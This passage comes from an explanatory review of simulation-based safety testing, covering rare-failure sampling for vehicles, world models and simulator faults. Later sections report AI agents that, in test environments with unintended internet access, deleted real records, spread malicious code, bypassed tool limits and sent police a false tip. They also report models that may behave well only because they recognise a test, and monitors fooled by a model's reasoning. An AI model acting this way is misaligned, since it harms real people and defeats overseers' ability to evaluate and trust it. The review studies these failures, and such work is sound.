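Here $f$ is the probability of failure, $g$ is how difficult the starting condition $x$ is, and $h$ is how failure-prone the version $\theta$ is. Weak versions fail often enough for the predictor to learn $g$. The predictor may misjudge $h$ for the final version, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the choice of tests doesn't change.

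Suppose that weak humanoids fall when they start leaning forward, but the finished one falls only from an unusually wide stance. The predictor would direct most tests to the forward-leaning poses, which the finished humanoid can handle. The search could take longer than random testing, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient in such a case and suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The random tests protect against a bad predictor only if the failure is common enough for them to find.

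### Removing the uneventful steps

In traffic, danger develops along the way, so choosing the starting condition is not enough. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies importance sampling at every step. In a small grid world, a second policy learns to put lava in the agent's way, and a weight at each step corrects for this interference. Estimating the failure rate took 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing. The episodes were longer, so steps fell by a smaller factor, from 78,300 to 8,884. The agent failed about once in 250 episodes, far more often than a road-ready car would.

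In real traffic, the second policy must learn which moves by other cars lead to a crash, but crashes are so rare that it gets almost no feedback. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues solve this by editing the training record. For each state, they estimate the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They then delete the states with no such risk and join the rest as if they were consecutive. If a car cuts in and a second car changes lanes 2.8 seconds later, this removes the 28 uneventful steps between the two moves.

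Uneventful steps contribute only noise to each update of the neural network. Feng and colleagues prove that removing them greatly reduces this noise without changing the average direction of the update. They first trained a policy to control the eight vehicles nearest a test car and make it crash. Removing uneventful steps eliminated 80.5% of the episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task, but the same algorithm learned it from the remaining steps.

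To estimate a crash rate, one study made the traffic around the vehicle being tested behave naturally most of the time. A neural network decides how likely the most threatening vehicle is to make a dangerous move at each moment. Training penalizes the network for crashes that have large weights in the estimate, because a few of them would make the estimate erratic.

Each test on a simulated two-lane highway covered 400 metres. In natural traffic, the test car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests. In the trained traffic, it crashed in about 3 of every 1,000, roughly 20,000 times as often. Once the trained-traffic results were weighted to correct for this difference, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching the same precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. For 25-kilometre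 drives, the factor was about 940.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two empty test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software. The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

Frequent crashes during training do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the crash rate. In one version, the network learned from data produced by its own latest policy. Crashes became much more frequent, but the final estimate was too low, so Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed policy instead.

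### When the stand-in drives differently

Deciding which states are dangerous requires some idea of how the tested car will react. Developers often lack access to its software, so they use a simpler driving model as a stand-in. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the stand-in was too cautious, and the test car could crash in situations that the stand-in would have survived. Because the method relied on the stand-in, it treated those situations as safe and hardly tested them, so its estimate never reached the true crash rate.

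The researchers then combined three stand-ins, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. With equal shares of each, the estimates for three different test cars were correct and needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than in natural traffic. Adjusting the shares to match how each car behaved during testing increased this reduction to between 43 and 46 times. Together, the stand-ins must still cover every state that is dangerous for the tested car.

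In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues from the same group went further and retrained the risk predictor itself during testing. They also reserved a fixed share of tests for situations drawn at their natural frequency, so no type of failure is completely excluded, even if the predictor misses it. But if one test in ten is random, a failure that the predictor misses takes ten times as many tests to appear as under purely random testing.

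Developers may also have no good guess about where failures lie. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tests the most difficult tasks first but warns that they may expose no failures. In that case, it recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

If a search can control everything around a car, it can nearly always cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment, leaving no time to react. Such a crash may show little about the tested system, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

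The search controls the disturbances at each step, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. A probability model states how likely each disturbance $x_t$ is in state $s_t$. The aim is to find

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the system fails}$$

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the best sequence is the most likely one. Suppose sensor errors follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. Four errors of one standard deviation are then about 400 times as likely as one error of four standard deviations followed by three perfect readings. If both sequences cause a crash, the search should return the four small errors.

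A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for failures. It loses points for choosing improbable disturbances, and many more if the episode ends without a failure. Researchers often make this second penalty larger the further the system stayed from failing, so the search can improve on near misses. The algorithm doesn't need access to the tested system's internal workings, and in one version of the method it needs to control only the simulator's random number generator.

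Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid each other, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the development team. They also ran ACAS X in parallel with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and looked for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers can use such comparisons to check whether an update introduces new weaknesses.

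*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In its experiments, deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, and found failures that were more likely to occur.

Sitorus and colleagues adapted the method for ships in 2026. Their search steers several vessels towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system and is penalised for abrupt turns that real vessels are unlikely to make. Different companies may supply the ship's simulated components as sealed programs, so the search can observe only part of what is happening. To compensate, it keeps a memory of earlier observations. The trained search also worked on new encounters and on another version of the collision-avoidance system.

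### Closing in on failure by stages

A rare failure can also be the last of several less rare steps. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that *subset simulation* estimates the probability of each step given the previous one, then multiplies these probabilities. Suppose a crash happens once in a million runs. Developers could set six decreasing distances to the nearest vehicle, ending at contact, so that one run in ten gets within the first, one in ten of those gets within the second, and so on. Each stage after the first varies the most dangerous runs from the previous stage. At a thousand runs per stage, this would take 6,000 runs, while random testing would need about a million to see one crash.

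Subset simulation requires a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the distance that some projects record instead of a yes-or-no label. Uesato and colleagues rejected it because they had only yes-or-no labels. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers in the industry already use similar techniques but find them difficult to apply when a scenario has many variables.

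A search for failures can also start from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a program that looks for near misses in simulations that ended without a failure, then restarts the simulations from those moments with small changes. Many of the near misses then turned into failures.

Until recently, researchers had tested most of these methods on simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor errors distort its apparent position. With random errors, the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, whereas a simple driving model that researchers often use collided in 40% of runs.

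Warner and colleagues compared two ways of finding the missing failures, adaptive stress testing and *diffusion-based failure sampling*. The second method starts with random sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It then repeats the process with the new errors.

After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion method in 3.1%. Each collision cost about 2 cents in cloud computing with stress testing and 52 cents with diffusion. But stress testing kept finding variations of one pattern, while the diffusion method's collisions were more varied and much more likely under the assumed sensor errors. The truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine diffusion collisions, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

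Neither percentage is a crash rate, because both methods choose errors that cause collisions. The 2,000 random runs give better evidence about the rate, but it is still limited. None of them failed, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a collision in as many as one run in 670.

### The frequency that a simulator cannot check

A weight is only as accurate as the developers' estimate of how often the situation arises in reality. Suppose the tyre lies in the lane on 1 trip in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000 as they believed. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. The test still puts the tyre in 5,000 runs and records 50 crashes. With the same weight of 0.0002, the estimated crash rate is still 1 in 1,000,000, which is ten times too low.

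The simulation can't reveal this mistake, because the developers set how often the tyre appears. More runs would only make the wrong figure look more precise. If its physics is good enough, the simulator can estimate how often the car crashes when it encounters a tyre, but estimating how often that happens requires data from real roads.

Traffic models involve many such frequencies. Feng and colleagues calculate the probability of an episode by multiplying the probabilities of the other vehicles' moves at every step. If the model underestimates the probability of each of 20 moves by 5%, it underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about 2.8. Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with results from their model of natural traffic. They built that model from recordings of real driving. It covers road layouts and the movements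 of other vehicles, and they suggest collecting more data to add conditions such as weather.

Warner and colleagues assumed that the truck's sensor errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, rather than measuring them. They treated this curve as the largest error that a safety specification would allow, and they argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This avoids an expensive measurement but leaves the real collision rate unknown. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates match real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct, so even a count of failures can mislead.

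Wrong frequencies can also change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose one version of a car crashes in 1% of encounters with a tyre in the road and 2% of encounters with black ice, and another version has the reverse rates. Even if a simulator measured all four percentages correctly, the developers would still need to know whether the car will meet tyres or ice more often to tell which version is safer.

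## Can a simulator learned from recordings show hazards that nobody recorded?

Developers can use recordings of the real world to estimate how often a tyre lies in the road, and also to train a neural network that replaces the handwritten simulator. Such a learned simulator is called a *world model*. It is most useful where the physics is slow or difficult to write by hand, as with cloth, liquids and people.

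The training data record what a machine's sensors measured and what the machine did at each step. The network receives the observations so far and the next action, and has to predict the next observation. A training program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, split the job into two parts. In simplified form they are

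$$z_t=e_\theta(h_t),\qquad (z_{t+1},\,o_{t+1},\,c_t)\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid z_t,a_t)$$

The first part compresses the history $h_t$ of observations and actions into an internal state $z_t$. Given action $a_t$, the second part predicts the next internal state, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the safety cost $c_t$.

To run a policy inside the model, developers supply one real starting observation. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. Developers can use these imagined episodes to train a policy or to test a finished one. A planner on the real machine can also use them to compare several courses of action before the machine moves.

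### Why the model may be wrong where danger lies

People mostly record machines that are working properly, and a log of robots that kept to the long route contains no falls. If a policy steps off the platform inside a world model trained on such a log, the model may well predict that the floor continues. A handwritten simulator would predict the fall, because it applies gravity even in situations nobody has recorded.

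More footage doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action there. For example, footage of a ledge recorded from a safe distance doesn't show what happens to a robot that steps off it, however much footage there is.

Errors also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each step adds one centimetre to the robot's predicted distance from a drop, after 50 steps the model will place the robot half a metre too far from the edge.

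Planning makes a model's errors more harmful because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, and an error can make a dangerous action look best. Suppose the model predicts outcomes correctly for 99% of plans but predicts excellent outcomes for the other 1%, which are dangerous. A planner that compares 100 random plans has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged plan, and it will then probably choose such a plan.

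### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can supply the missing knowledge of danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The program uses a world model to compose imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels. The controller acts in the real environment only after this training, and it plans with the world model and the predicted labels.

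The program composes four kinds of episode. Some are those on which the networks disagree most. Others are those they rate highest, which lets the person catch bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good. A third kind has the lowest ratings, and adds unsafe states that ordinary behaviour would seldom reach. The last kind differs as much as possible from everything the person has already labelled. For each kind, the program looks for the episode $\tau$ that maximizes

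$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the episode serves that purpose and $p_\phi$ is its probability under the world model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the episodes realistic, and a small one lets them stray from anything the model considers likely.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a flat map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training but near the trap in the final test. Methods that could collect feedback only on real training episodes rarely encountered the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. The ReQueST networks recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one.

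This is weaker evidence about unrecorded hazards than it seems. In this task $\lambda$ was zero, so ReQueST could request a label for any position on the map, even if the world model couldn't predict a way there. The labels came from a simulated person, a program that already had the trap's location. Each position was also just a pair of coordinates, which made it easy to request labels for unvisited places. In a car-racing game, where each state was an image, ReQueST worked best when it stayed within what the world model predicted. Reddy and colleagues note that people find unrealistic images hard to label.

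They also trained their world models on random behaviour, which can itself lead to unsafe states. They argue that developers can spread this risk over many later tasks, and suggest safe demonstrations or records of past failures as alternatives.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the version with demonstrations. Their agent had to collect apples on a platform without walls, using only small first-person images. The platform was a computer simulation standing in for the real world. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering around it, with instructions to explore everything without falling off. The researchers trained a world model on the resulting 10 million or so frames and used it to generate 700 short clips. People then spent ten hours in total drawing a reward curve for each clip. The curve rose as the agent approached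 an apple and dropped to its lowest value as soon as the agent came close to the edge.

In the test environment, the agent compared 128 imagined futures, followed the best one for 50 steps and then compared again. A standard learning algorithm fell off the platform more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all the falls during its training were mistakes by contractors. It collected an average of two of the three apples, while the standard algorithm collected all three.

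Rahtz and colleagues then deleted every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model on the rest, and collected new reward curves for its clips. The agent's safety did not change significantly, so a world model trained without any falls was good enough for training an agent to avoid them. This is probably because the remaining recordings still showed the edge from close up. The model only had to predict the approach to the edge, and the contractors knew that a fall would follow.

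The method therefore depends on hazards giving some warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest recording similar accidents with low stakes, such as dropped plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain. People must also be able to recognise the danger.

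The world model also had trouble with hazards outside the camera's view. In another version of the task, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. If the blocks were missing from the first image, the world model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers always started the agent facing the middle of the arena. A household robot may not see every hazard when it starts.

The predictions were also often poor. Apples flickered on and off, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues say that their world models were not accurate enough to check whether a finished agent was safe. They chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the test environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world.

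### Treating the unpredictable as unsafe

The contractors had to give a neutral score to any clip that was too blurry to judge. Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), instead treats a situation that the world model can't predict well as if it were a failure.

The world model is an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose disagreement indicates an unfamiliar situation, as with the safety critics. The program counts a state-action pair as predictable if the uncertainty of the ensemble's combined prediction for that pair is below a fixed threshold.

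A safety filter then learns to keep the system in states that are both safe and predictable. At each step, it allows some actions and forbids the rest. If the control policy chooses a forbidden action, the system takes the nearest allowed one instead. In the pole-balancing test, the filter allows almost any push when the pole is upright and moving slowly. As the pole tilts further or moves faster, the filter increasingly restricts the cart to pushes in one direction.

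The filter trains entirely inside the world model. It earns one point for each step in the permitted region and gets a large penalty for leaving it, which also ends the run. With a discount of $\gamma$, a run that leaves the region after $T$ steps has a total score of

$$Q=\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99, the filter's score is −100 if the system leaves immediately and approaches 100 if it never leaves. A score of zero means the system will leave after about 69 steps, so the score also indicates how much time is left. A small extra penalty discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

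Once the filter passes a test inside the model, the control policy starts to act in the real environment under the filter's supervision. The program adds the new data to the record, retrains the world model and repeats the process. A better model can predict more situations, so the permitted region grows and the filter can become less restrictive.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart that had to balance a pole while driving to a goal and on a walking robot with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods they compared it with, and at most one per run on the cart. The counts start after each method has its initial data or, for methods that did not use those data, after an equal amount of pre-training. A method that ignored safety earned more reward on both tasks.

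On the cart, the permitted region expanded until it included the goal, which was far from anything in the initial data. The region grew much less on the walking robot, whose reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider this slow expansion in complex systems a limitation of the method.

Dyna-SAuR records few real failures because it is designed to avoid them, but it makes heavy use of imagined ones. It often restarts the filter's training from states in earlier runs that left the permitted region. The cart failed more often without these restarts and a similar emphasis on the most successful runs.

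The method also requires developers to define failure in advance. In both tests, a failure meant that a position or an angle had crossed a set limit, so the world model only had to predict motion. A hazard that looks like ordinary ground is harder to predict. Networks trained on a hundred firm floor tiles will probably all predict that a loose one is firm too. Wang and colleagues cite work in which uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to guide learning. They add that estimates can be accurate on average and still be wrong for the plans that a planner selects, because it chooses the plans with the best predicted outcomes.

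### Borrowing knowledge from general video

Hazards such as scissors may be missing from a robot's own recordings but are common in internet video. Google DeepMind's Veo generates video from written descriptions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Veo further on recordings of robots. Given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses, the adapted model generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The robot's control policy chooses movements based on these images, and the model generates the next images from those movements, for eight seconds in total.

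The researchers first checked whether the model could predict ordinary performance. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed tabletop robot in the model and on real hardware. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. They then used an image editor to add new objects, distracting toys and coloured tablecloths to photographs of the table, and recreated the edited scenes in reality. The model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and distracting toys the least. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

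To look for unsafe behaviour, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that each paired an image with a request to the robot. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to keep only scenes that contained a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a full glass, and whose danger could be judged only from the image and request together. Each scene also had to leave something open, such as which of two bottles the person meant or where to grip a knife, or place a person within the robot's reach. The researchers left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate check could reject those without simulation.

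The paper describes two unsafe behaviours. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the robot closed the lid without removing them, which could break the screen. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

These two cases show that a video model can reveal a hazard before anyone sets it up in reality, but not how reliably it does so. The paper doesn't report how many scenes the researchers generated, how many led to unsafe behaviour in the model, or whether any predicted behaviour failed to appear on the real robot. The 1,600 real trials don't provide this information, because they measured whether the robot completed its tasks.

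The model is also weak at simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. This weakness matters for safety because both unsafe behaviours involved contact. A video can also show a gripper touching a hand without showing how hard it presses. The model could not show hazards that take longer than eight seconds to develop.

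Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a similar tool for cars in February 2026. The Waymo World Model is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser light. Ordinary video contains no lidar data, so the model has to predict what the sensor would measure in scenes that no Waymo car has encountered.

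Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a drive out of a fire and an encounter with an elephant. Others are closer to everyday traffic, such as a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or send the car along a different route from the recorded one. Rerouting the car lets them test whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from real footage.

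The announcement contains many example videos but no measurements of accuracy. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, a news report on the launch, notes that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's record on public roads is evidence about its cars, so it can't show whether the lidar data for a simulated elephant are right. Developers could compare the model's predictions with real recordings of common scenes, but they may have no recordings of the rarest ones. They also don't know how often these rare scenes occur, so they can't weight the simulated crashes to estimate a crash rate.

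### How a prediction error becomes an unsafe decision

How sharp or realistic a video looks does not reliably show whether it is accurate enough about what an action causes to support a safe choice. Wang and colleagues therefore trace each error from its source to the harm it causes and the data it leaves behind.

Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view, and the model's internal state no longer represents the obstacle as a result. The model then predicts a clear path, so its estimate of the safety cost of driving straight ahead is too low. That plan ranks first, and the robot carries it out and hits the obstacle. The collision also changes the data the system learns from next. An error can start or stop at any of these steps.

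The survey calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plans are allowed or which one ranks as safest. For example, a robot may use an edge only if its estimated chance of slipping is at most 5%. If the model predicts 8% when the true chance is 10%, the robot still stays off the edge. If the model predicts 4% when the true chance is 6%, the robot takes an edge it should have avoided. Both predictions are too low by two percentage points, so an average error over all predictions would count them equally, even though only the second is decision-critical.

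Wang and colleagues also distinguish four levels of evidence: a model's predictions, the plans chosen with it, the resulting behaviour, and safety over a long deployment. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Waymo's videos provide no measurements at any of these levels. The two reproduced scenes from the Veo study are evidence about real behaviour, but only in those scenes. Rahtz and Eisele and their colleagues counted actual failures over many runs, though only in simulated environments. Few experiments in the surveyed works measure both how confident a model is about hazardous actions and how risky the chosen plans turn out to be.

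A safety filter can introduce an error into the data used to train the next world model. Suppose the control policy proposes a step off the platform, the filter replaces it with a step back, and the robot stays standing. If the log pairs the proposed action with this outcome, the next world model will learn that stepping off the platform is safe. Wang and colleagues say that a model of the robot's physics must learn from the action the robot took. A model of the robot and its filter together can learn from the proposed action, but its predictions hold only while the same filter is in place.

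## Do failures in a simulated environment really cost nothing?

A crash in a simulator injures nobody, but developers still pay for the computing and for the work of making the simulator accurate. Some of the failures they record are also bugs in the simulator. Simulated failures are harmless only if nothing the controller does in the simulator can affect the outside world. This isolation was breached in several tests of AI systems in 2026, though Carey's 2016 post had treated such a breach as a theoretical worry.

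### What a simulator costs

A simulated failure can cost very little. At the prices in the truck study by Warner and colleagues, a thousand collisions would cost $20 or $520 in cloud computing, depending on the search method.

Showing that failures are rare costs far more. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for self-driving cars would take 11 million hours to drive at 25 miles per hour. Suppose a simulator runs ten times faster than real time on a computer that costs a dollar an hour. Driving that distance once would cost $1.1 million. A more detailed simulator that runs only in real time would raise the cost to $11 million.

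Making a simulator accurate also takes human labour and real machines. Rahtz and colleagues needed 170 hours of human work to train an agent for one small platform, and Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials to check their video model. A simulator reduces the need for real trials, but developers still need some to check it.

### When the learner exploits a fault

A programming error in a simulator, like a wrong prediction in a world model, can make a terrible action look excellent. The agent will then tend to find that action during training and repeat it.

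Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected cases of this kind in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In digital evolution, a program repeatedly makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps those that score best. In one case, Robert Feldt used it to design a controller for a braking system that catches a landing aircraft with a cable. The controller had to stop the aircraft while keeping the forces on it low. It soon achieved nearly perfect scores by braking so violently that the force was too large a number for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded the force as zero.

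Such braking would be disastrous on a real aircraft. A safety critic trained on these records would learn that the most violent braking is the safest, because the log shows no force at the moment of greatest danger. That reading results from a limit on the size of stored numbers, so it contains no information about aircraft.

The scoring rule can be wrong even when the physics is right. In another case from the collection, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on how fast they moved. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well because they moved quickly as they fell over. In the ledge example, a rule like this would have counted a fall as a success.

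Simulator faults can also create hazards that don't exist in the real system. Suppose the robot's foot sinks slightly into a simulated floor tile, and the simulator corrects the overlap by throwing the robot off the platform. The log then contains a fall that no real robot would suffer, and the critic learns to avoid a harmless tile. Developers can rerun the episode with smaller time steps or in a second simulator. If the fall disappears, the original simulation probably caused it.

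### When a test can reach the real world

A driving simulator has no connection to a road, but test environments for AI agents are harder to isolate. These agents are language models that run commands, open web pages and fill in forms. Their test environments use the same kinds of network connection as their real work, so one wrong setting can connect a test to real systems.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The models were attempting cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In one incident, a model deleted records belonging to a real company. In another, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that a model had published. Anthropic believes none of the four would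 have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Finding the incidents took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a run) and found three incidents. In August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

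The incidents also show that a harmful run can be mislabeled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the incident with the malicious software, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors relied on that description. A developer using them to label unsafe states would have recorded the run as safe.

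On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further, less serious actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They occurred during both tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far, but gave few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved.

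Developers can't undo such an action by resetting the simulator, and it can go unnoticed for months. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted false information about an unsolved killing to a police website on 18 July. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

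Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard the company had already added, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

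Testers sometimes leave the connection open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, wanted to find out what the models could do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. It therefore gave them open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, one model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

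AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the incident caused no real-world harm. It concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Its cyber tests no longer include open internet access as standard.

### When a model recognises the test

Isolation makes a test safer, but it can also make the test easier to recognise. A simulated website may lack details that a real one has. A language model can pick up on such clues, unlike a car's braking controller, which has no comparable concept of being tested.

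AISI studied this in a follow-up conducted entirely in simulation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models cybersecurity exercises in 100 scenarios. Each exercise named a permitted target, and the researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, in none.

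This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also recognised the test much more often, although Mythos 5's written reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues so can't tell how much of the drop came from better training and how much from models behaving well because they had recognised the test. If recognition explains much of the drop, the new models' behaviour in the test does not represent their behaviour in use.

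A model that recognises a simulation may also take harmful actions because nobody can get hurt there, so a test could overstate the danger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat harmful actions as important evidence when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the environment is simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5's reasoning also included the claim that its targets were simulated, but they were real people.

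Anthropic puts more weight on training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report, describes this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced one of the underlying problems, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. This supports the training explanation but doesn't rule out that recognition also had an effect.

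In Anthropic's own simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. The two tests used different tasks and counted different actions, so neither set of figures refutes the other. But a developer who had run only one test would have judged the danger of the newer models very differently depending on which one it was.

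### The reality gap for software agents

A test can differ from real use in ways that have nothing to do with whether a model recognises it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers on AI agents are rediscovering the reality gap that robotics has studied for years. They define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

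where $\psi_s$ is the policy's score on some measure in simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in reality. They trace the difference to four parts of the problem: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what happens after an action, and how the reward is calculated.

Observations in real use might differ from those in simulation because of a dirty camera lens on a robot, or because a software agent receives typing errors, badly transcribed speech or an unfamiliar language. The available actions can also differ, as when an agent trained with a few clearly distinct tools has to choose between several that overlap or have misleading names. A simulated tool usually returns a clean result at once, whereas a real one may time out or return an incomplete one. This can matter for safety because an agent that has never encountered a timeout may pay twice if a payment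 goes through but the confirmation never arrives. The simulation's reward can also leave out delays and fees that matter in real use.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with results from an earlier study of tool use in several languages. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered a value in the user's language where the software accepted only English. The table shows how often each model's tool calls contained errors.

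| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
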